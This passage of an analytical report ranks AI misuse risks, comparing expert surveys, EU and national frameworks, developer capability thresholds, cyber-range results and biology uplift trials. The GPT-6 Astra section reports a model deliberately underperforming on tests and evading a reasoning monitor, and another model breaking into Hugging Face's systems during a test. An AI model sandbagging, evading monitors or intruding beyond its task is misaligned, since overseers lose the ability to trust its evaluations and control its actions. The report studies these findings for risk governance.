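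A separate question asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (both 21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so these shares reflect real preferences, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the top risk.

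Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th on this list of concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that seemed prominent from outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. Both explanations are plausible. Millions of people could come to depend on chatbots in ways that make their lives a little worse, and that would probably score low on a scale based on deaths, financial losses and harm to rights.

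### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

The figures can't be added up to give a total risk, because many of the events can happen together. Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose a race between developers led one of them to release an unsafe model, and a terrorist used the model to start a pandemic. That single disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps governance failure.

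If the estimates came from one consistent forecaster, they would limit the chance of at least one catastrophe only loosely:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

For this list, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5% and 100%. The low end applies if the other catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Shared causes would normally lower that chance. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, so their study does not support a prediction of almost certain catastrophe by 2030.

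### How far to trust the numbers

The panel was large but not representative. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 79% were from Europe or North America, while 17 were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Of the 227 whose type of employer it lists, only 12 worked for a government. Saeri and colleagues recruited some of the experts through a public form where people nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't. A government in Africa or Asia could reasonably ask whether experts there would have chosen the same priorities.

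Experts rated only the risks in their own fields. This drew on relevant knowledge, but it also meant that different people rated different risks. Someone who has spent years studying dangerous capabilities may have chosen the subject because it frightened them. Part of the difference between two risks' ratings may therefore come from differences between the experts who rated them.

Another problem is that the severity scale treats 100 deaths, 900,000 deaths and an authoritarian takeover as equally severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths at the same level. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The gap exists because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after pilot testers found the original one too low.

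The scale is also ambiguous about time. At least one expert, commenting anonymously on fraud and cyberattacks, spread the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe over five years and argued that losses had already passed the resulting $20 billion a year. On that reading, ordinary fraud can add up to a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses to cyber-enabled crime for 2025. At that rate, losses in the United States alone would pass $100 billion in five years, although the FBI linked only about 4% of the 2025 losses to AI. Other experts may have imagined a single disaster, so the published averages may mix answers to two very different questions.

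Forecasters have given much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about a sixtieth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the tournaments asked about more extreme events, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, which a consistent forecaster would consider less likely. The different definitions explain some of the gap, but it is unclear how much because the two groups were not asked the same question.

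There is still good reason to suspect that the Delphi figures are too high. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues accept this, but they chose specialists because they wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. That is weak reassurance, because a 2% risk might call for a different policy from a 20% one.

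A direct comparison would ask both groups the same questions. In a summary of a June 2024 meeting, the OECD (2024) described plans for one with the forecasting company Hypermind, covering possible benefits and risks of AI. Until such comparisons exist for all 24 risks, the order in the Delphi study is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the order would not change if the experts exaggerated every risk by about the same factor.

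Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, including guidelines for American dams. But they call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The finding that 18 risks reached 10% is therefore a good reason for governments to investigate those risks further, but it is too uncertain to justify a legal duty by itself.

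The study also gives little help in choosing between policies, because the experts were not asked which mitigations would work or what they would cost. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, presents stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to. The experts did say who should be responsible, and some discussed mitigations in their comments, but the case for these measures is mainly the research team's own inference. It may well be right, but it is not backed by 272 experts as the severity scores are.

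### The OECD ranking and the Paris Call survey

Two earlier and smaller exercises also put misuse near the top. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which grew to more than 65 members, began scoring possible risks in August 2023. According to a summary of the group's second meeting (OECD, 2024), members rated each risk from 0 to 10 for importance, meaning how important it was for governments to focus on it, given the size and probability of its effects. They also rated its "actionability", or how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it given the political will.

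According to Rice and Lindsey Curtet, the group rated the facilitation of cyberattacks the most important of the 38 risks on the final list. The summary of the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) also lists increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks first among its priority risks. Others include manipulation, disinformation and fraud; concentration of power; incidents in critical systems; and greater inequality and poverty.

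Some members thought the early scores favoured familiar subjects, and cyberattacks are more familiar than most of the alternatives. The actionability score is also limited because it measures only whether like-minded countries could make progress together, not whether rivals such as the United States and China could.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet got a different order from a survey for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, an initiative set up in 2018. Fifty people in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, responded in January and February 2025, and a third described their AI expertise as basic. Respondents ranked five types of misuse by severity: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; fraud; information manipulation; and harmful developments in the life sciences. They consistently treated cyberattacks as serious but rarely as the worst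 threat, particularly compared with weapons. Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest that respondents may have seen the cyber risk as at least partly manageable.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The OECD group considered probability as well as severity, which favours cyberattacks because they happen so often. The Paris Call question was only about severity, which favours weapons that could kill many people. The Delphi study can't show which risk is greater, because it combines cyberattacks and weapons in a single item.

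The Paris Call result is also much less certain. Even a random sample of 50 people would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The two exercises are also not fully independent. Pablo Rice co-wrote the Paris Call analysis and took part in the Delphi study, and five other contributors to the Paris Call analysis co-wrote the Delphi study. Misuse is a leading risk in both exercises, and this agreement is still useful evidence, but it comes partly from the same group of specialists.

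### Why some rankings put present-day harms first

Rankings based on past incidents tend to give more weight to harms that are already happening. AI Harmonics, which works from recorded incidents, gave political and physical harms its highest scores and could not score an AI-assisted pandemic. Ranking cyber threats by how common they are has a similar effect. Rice and Lindsey Curtet note that traditional threats such as ransomware, fraud and identity theft remain the most common, and warn that too much emphasis on emerging risks diverts attention from these threats.

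The OECD group had a similar debate at its June 2024 meeting. Several members wanted to study artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. According to the OECD, one participant proposed prioritizing the risks with the strongest evidence and the largest impact instead. This would keep governments from focusing on speculative risks, but it could leave them unprepared for a new kind of attack, since there may be no strong evidence that an attack is possible until one succeeds.

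The Delphi scale may instead be biased toward security disasters, because its thresholds are easier to imagine for them than for gradual social change, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. An expert can picture a cyberattack that shuts down a continent's power grid, but millions of slightly unfair hiring decisions never produce a single event that looks like a catastrophe. The scores date from late 2025, so they do not reflect any misuse since then.

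Experts disagree partly about numbers that nobody can yet measure well. Suppose a common form of fraud costs $1 billion every year, and a rare attack would cost $200 billion. The attack should rank above the fraud by expected harm if it has a 1% chance of happening each year, but below it if the chance is 0.4%. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much, and neither has enough evidence to prove the other wrong.

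## How do laws and company policies turn rankings into priorities?

Lawmakers and companies have to act before experts agree on estimates of AI risk, so they attach duties to things they can observe more easily. The European Union's AI Act bases duties mainly on what a system is for, while the largest AI developers base theirs on what a model can do. National risk registers, such as the UK's, rank emergencies that could harm the country, whatever their cause. The choice of what to assess affects how much attention misuse gets.

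### The EU AI Act: duties by use

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in the usual way, by probability and severity. But legislators sorted the main uses of AI in advance, so a company does not combine the two to find out which rules apply to it.

EU lawmakers banned some practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of high-risk systems, the next tier down, must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and make human oversight possible. This tier covers safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, and stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border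 management among these fields. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly face transparency rules, and most other systems face no new duties.

Risk tiers based on use depend on the purpose the provider intends, so they are poorly suited to deliberate misuse. Under the Act, an AI system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud is explicitly exempt from that category. The tool a fraudster uses to clone a voice is not high-risk either. Its provider must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, but a bank customer on the phone can't hear that mark, and the fraudster can choose a tool whose maker ignores the rule. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it now bans "nudifier" apps, which make sexualised images of real people without their consent. A ban on these apps is easier to write than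 one on voice cloning because abuse is their main purpose.

When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider, among other things, whether a system has already caused harm, whether people can avoid relying on it, and how easily someone could reverse its effects. Multiplying likelihood by impact would not account for the last two factors.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), changed the timetable.

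| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Full enforcement powers over those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

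AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the December 2026 dates. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk rules, but legislators postponed them so that technical standards and guidance would be ready first. The law can therefore rank a use as high-risk years before the safeguards for it apply.

### Systemic risks and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act sorts these models by capability instead. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then assess and reduce that risk.

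The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three are largely about misuse. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights.

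For each risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, it can express the result as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, so Cox's objections to matrices apply here too. The developer must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached, or justify another test of acceptability. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

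For example, a developer might define three tiers of cyber-offence capability: explaining known flaws, exploiting them without help, and finding new flaws in well-protected systems. If its model scored just below the third tier, the developer should still prepare that tier's safeguards because the score falls within the safety margin. The developer may proceed only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

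The Code does not specify an acceptable probability of disaster. Developers write their own criteria and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can challenge a developer's reasoning, but two developers could still accept different levels of the same risk. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the start of the office's full enforcement role.

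### How companies choose which capabilities to track

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that require extra safeguards when a model's abilities reach set levels, called capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest rules for choosing what to track. It sets five criteria and defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The criteria exclude many risks, as applying them to fraud with cloned voices shows.

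| Criterion | What it requires | Fraud with cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Only if many small frauds count together |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: testers can measure how convincing a voice is |
| Severe | A realistic scenario that reaches the severe-harm bar | No: the FBI linked $893 million of losses in 2025 to AI |
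| Net new | An outcome that 2021's tools could not produce at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Partly: the fraud is old, but convincing voices are now cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly remedy | Each loss is immediate, but banks can refund some victims |

None of the criteria is based on how probable the harm is. "Plausible" means only that someone can describe how the harm would happen. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

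Even a very severe harm can lose its formal threshold if a company can't measure the relevant AI ability. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked group, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The company still researches the risk and trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on "catastrophic" risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. It has no threshold for cyberattacks.

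Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and define a "critical capability level" as the minimum ability it would need to do so. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

Developers have good reasons to start with severity. The probability of an AI-assisted pandemic is hard to estimate because there are no past cases to count and it depends on the plans of people the developer doesn't know. But the developer can test what its model is able to do before releasing it. A catastrophe also leaves little chance to learn from the mistake. OpenAI adds that a high threshold helps the gravest risks get proportionate attention. The company considers likelihood later, when it assesses how probable severe harm would be with its planned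 safeguards in place.

### From a written threshold to a test score

OpenAI has two levels for each tracked capability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

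OpenAI defines its risk thresholds in words, so it has to choose tests and passing scores for them. A model meets the High threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic training meaningful help ("uplift") in making a known biological or chemical threat. One of the tests uses 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 human experts averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI set its warning score at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. The model passed the warning score on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution.

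These scores show that a model knows a lot about laboratory work, but they can't show how many attacks it would make possible. The Critical scores for biology are even less certain. OpenAI chose provisional thresholds for three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but it conceded in its version history that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

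Thresholds also fail if a model hides its abilities, so a company that relies on test scores needs to know that its models are doing their best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so these tests show that it can deliberately underperform, but not that it tends to do so on its own.

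### GPT-6 Astra: from threshold to release

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework then requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

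On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

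On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) after tests on browsers and operating systems, and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later.

The rating led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and restrict its most dangerous functions. It is less clear whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold does not explain the whole delay. The announcement of 1 September described the safeguards but did not set out a separate Critical standard against which an outsider could check them.

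In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, although it was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security rules. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and it also decided when its model had crossed it, how much work to stop and when to resume.

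The case also showed that checks before release come too late for some risks, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore covers research and internal use as well as release.

### National frameworks in China and the UK

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* suggests grading a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, such as opaque or easily manipulated models; those that come from applying it; and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The second group includes misuse for cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

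It makes sense to count the scale of deployment, because a small flaw in a system with 500 million users can do more damage than a large flaw in a system with 500 users. But scale is only a rough guide to the likelihood of harm. A terrorist needs just one copy of a dangerous model, so a rarely used system could still be the greatest danger. The framework is guidance, and China imposes binding duties through separate laws and regulations.

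The UK's *National Risk Register* uses a risk matrix with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from pandemics and floods to terrorist attacks. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate how likely that scenario is. The scenario is a severe version of the event that leaves out the most improbable extremes.

The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact bands for deaths are 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000. Most of the limits are about five times the previous one, so adding a risk's two band numbers would roughly track expected deaths. This did not work for the hypothetical company because its bands were uneven. The top impact band is still a problem, because it would include both an accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 500,000.

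Officials assess the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, so an attack and a flood with the same likelihood rating on the matrix may not be equally likely over the same period. If the danger stays constant, an attack with a 5% chance in two years has about a 12% chance in five.

The matrix has no separate entry for AI misuse. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would belong under cyberattacks on electricity infrastructure, and AI could make that attack more likely or more damaging. This suits emergency planners, who have to restore the power whichever tool the attackers used. But it can hide a common cause, since one new model could make several of the listed risks more likely at once. The government covers AI more directly in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which deals with long-term pressures.

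| Scheme | What it ranks | Who ranks it | Scale | Where misuse falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly uses of AI | EU legislators and the Commission | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, no new duties | Mostly outside the high-risk class; a few bans |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks of a model | The developer, under the AI Office | Tiers the developer defines | Prominent in three of the four required risks |
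| OpenAI | Model capabilities | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | High and Critical | Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities |
| Anthropic | Model capabilities and how people rely on them | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Four separate thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Model capabilities | The company | Critical capability levels | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
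| China's framework | Risks by origin | A national standards committee | Graded by setting, intelligence and scale | Risks from applying AI |
| UK register | Emergencies | The government | Five bands each for likelihood and impact | Spread across existing types of attack |

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The three companies study similar technology, but they choose different misuse risks to track. Persuasion is the clearest case. OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed a response from society. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still had to do its part even if a wider response was needed. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and the EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk. The law led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation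 again in a separate framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets European and Californian rules.

Developers can also be vague about what their thresholds require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, criticized the standard for High safeguards for not making clear how much assurance would be enough. The Astra case suggests the same concern applies to the Critical level.

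Competition gives developers a reason to use that freedom. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, a clause that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

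People usually defend company thresholds by arguing that developers understand their models best and acted before governments did. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU drew on these companies' policies. These are good reasons to let developers propose thresholds, but not to let them judge their own results. Anthropic, itself a developer, thinks that in the long term it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

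Governments may also set a lower threshold than companies do. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. That is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Even a lower threshold for a single incident would leave out most fraud, which reaches large totals through thousands of small losses. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that these frameworks are only part of their safety work, and that usage policies and other safeguards deal with less extreme harms. This division is reasonable, since a scam and an engineered pandemic need different precautions, but it works only if someone also takes the common harms seriously. For example, OpenAI investigates influence operations and bans political manipulation,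 but under its Preparedness Framework no persuasion score would now require it to delay a model. The EU's high-risk class protects people from some everyday harms in hiring and lending, but it does little about scammers who use cloned voices. For their victims, criminal law and the bank's refund policy probably matter more than any of the thresholds.

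## What does the evidence say about the likelihood and impact of AI misuse?

A model can cross a company's capability threshold without anyone misusing it, and fraudsters can do a lot of damage with tools that never come near one. To estimate the harm from misuse, an assessor needs to know how often people try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance that each succeeds × average loss

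Three kinds of evidence help estimate these terms. Capability tests measure what an AI system can do under set conditions, which mostly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, to estimate how much AI changes that chance. Incident records cover real attempts and losses, but only those that somebody noticed and connected to AI. The available evidence varies by type of misuse. For cyberattacks there are many tests and some records, while the evidence on fraud consists mostly of records. For biological weapons there are tests and uplift studies, but no AI-assisted pandemic has occurred.

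### Tests of cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

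Progress since then has been fast. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for Zero Energy, a much harder network.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
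|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

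Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Luck can't explain the jump on Zero Energy, because twelve successes in twelve imply a true rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, never succeeded.

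The institute also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The measure is now close to its limit because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute would need longer tasks to see where such models start to fail.

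The institute meant Zero Energy to last longer than its earlier ranges. It built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps and this time did not plant a weak route for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline were the fastest run, which cost about $50. Comparing those five hours with the five months of construction, as some reports do, shows nothing about how human attackers would have done, because building a network and breaking into one are different jobs.

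Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore resembles an attack by someone who already has some access to the network, and it is weak evidence of whether the models could break in from outside. The effect of other conditions is less clear. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

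The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use GPT-6.2 Astra in that form. OpenAI released it with tighter restrictions on cybersecurity help and vets people who want broader access. The test result would directly raise the likelihood of an attack only if an attacker got past those restrictions, stole the model or found an unrestricted one that is about as good.

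The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might do better with more time or better tools. The results are a floor for the models' abilities, but not for their success against real companies, which could be much lower when defenders fight back. But at $168 a run, an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. $10,000 would pay for about 59 runs against different networks, and if defenders stopped 49 out of every 50, the attacker would still expect about one break-in.

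A separate evaluation also suggests that the jump was real. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Both evaluations measure attack skills, so neither shows how much the same models would help defenders.

### How much does AI help novices in biology?

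The AI Security Institute reports that leading AI models score far above experts on a set of biology questions. The experts, who had PhDs or equivalent experience, scored 38%. The institute adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. Many biosecurity specialists worry most about people with no training, because there are so many more of them. Two controlled studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps such people and reached very different results.

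Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer programming tasks, either with AI or with only the internet. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

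In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The judges did not know which group a participant was in.

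| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. The AI group got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group also came to see AI as less useful, while the other group increasingly believed it would have helped them.

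The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps novices. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI could therefore have reduced success by about a third or more than doubled it, but a modest improvement is most likely. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

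Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people can get enough rare knowledge to attempt harmful misuse. Hong and colleagues conclude that success on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. Both can be right, because the studies measured different obstacles. AI made the right answer much easier to find, but novices in the laboratory still had to carry out the work themselves. The dispute is over which obstacle stops more would-be attackers, and neither study recruited participants with enough training to settle it. A trained biologist who lacked one piece of specialist knowledge might gain more from AI than a beginner who could not yet keep cells alive.

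The laboratory trial could also overstate or understate the risk. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual safety filters, which a real attacker might not have, and about half of them studied a biological subject. But they worked alone, had only four hours of training in using AI, and used models from mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues found that models working by themselves often beat the novices who were using them, so people with more practice could probably get more out of the same models. The filters may not be much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

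The most important limit on both studies is the age of the models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as human experts on a test of virology problems in 2026, so a trial with such a model might not find the same small effect. The effect might still be small if the main obstacle is manual skill, but only another laboratory trial could show that.

### What the records of cyberattacks show

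In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were using software that lets AI agents run much of an attack. Security professionals had first developed this software to test their own defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

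The agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by humans working without such tools, but were not a new kind of attack. The attackers exploited known weaknesses with widely available tools, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

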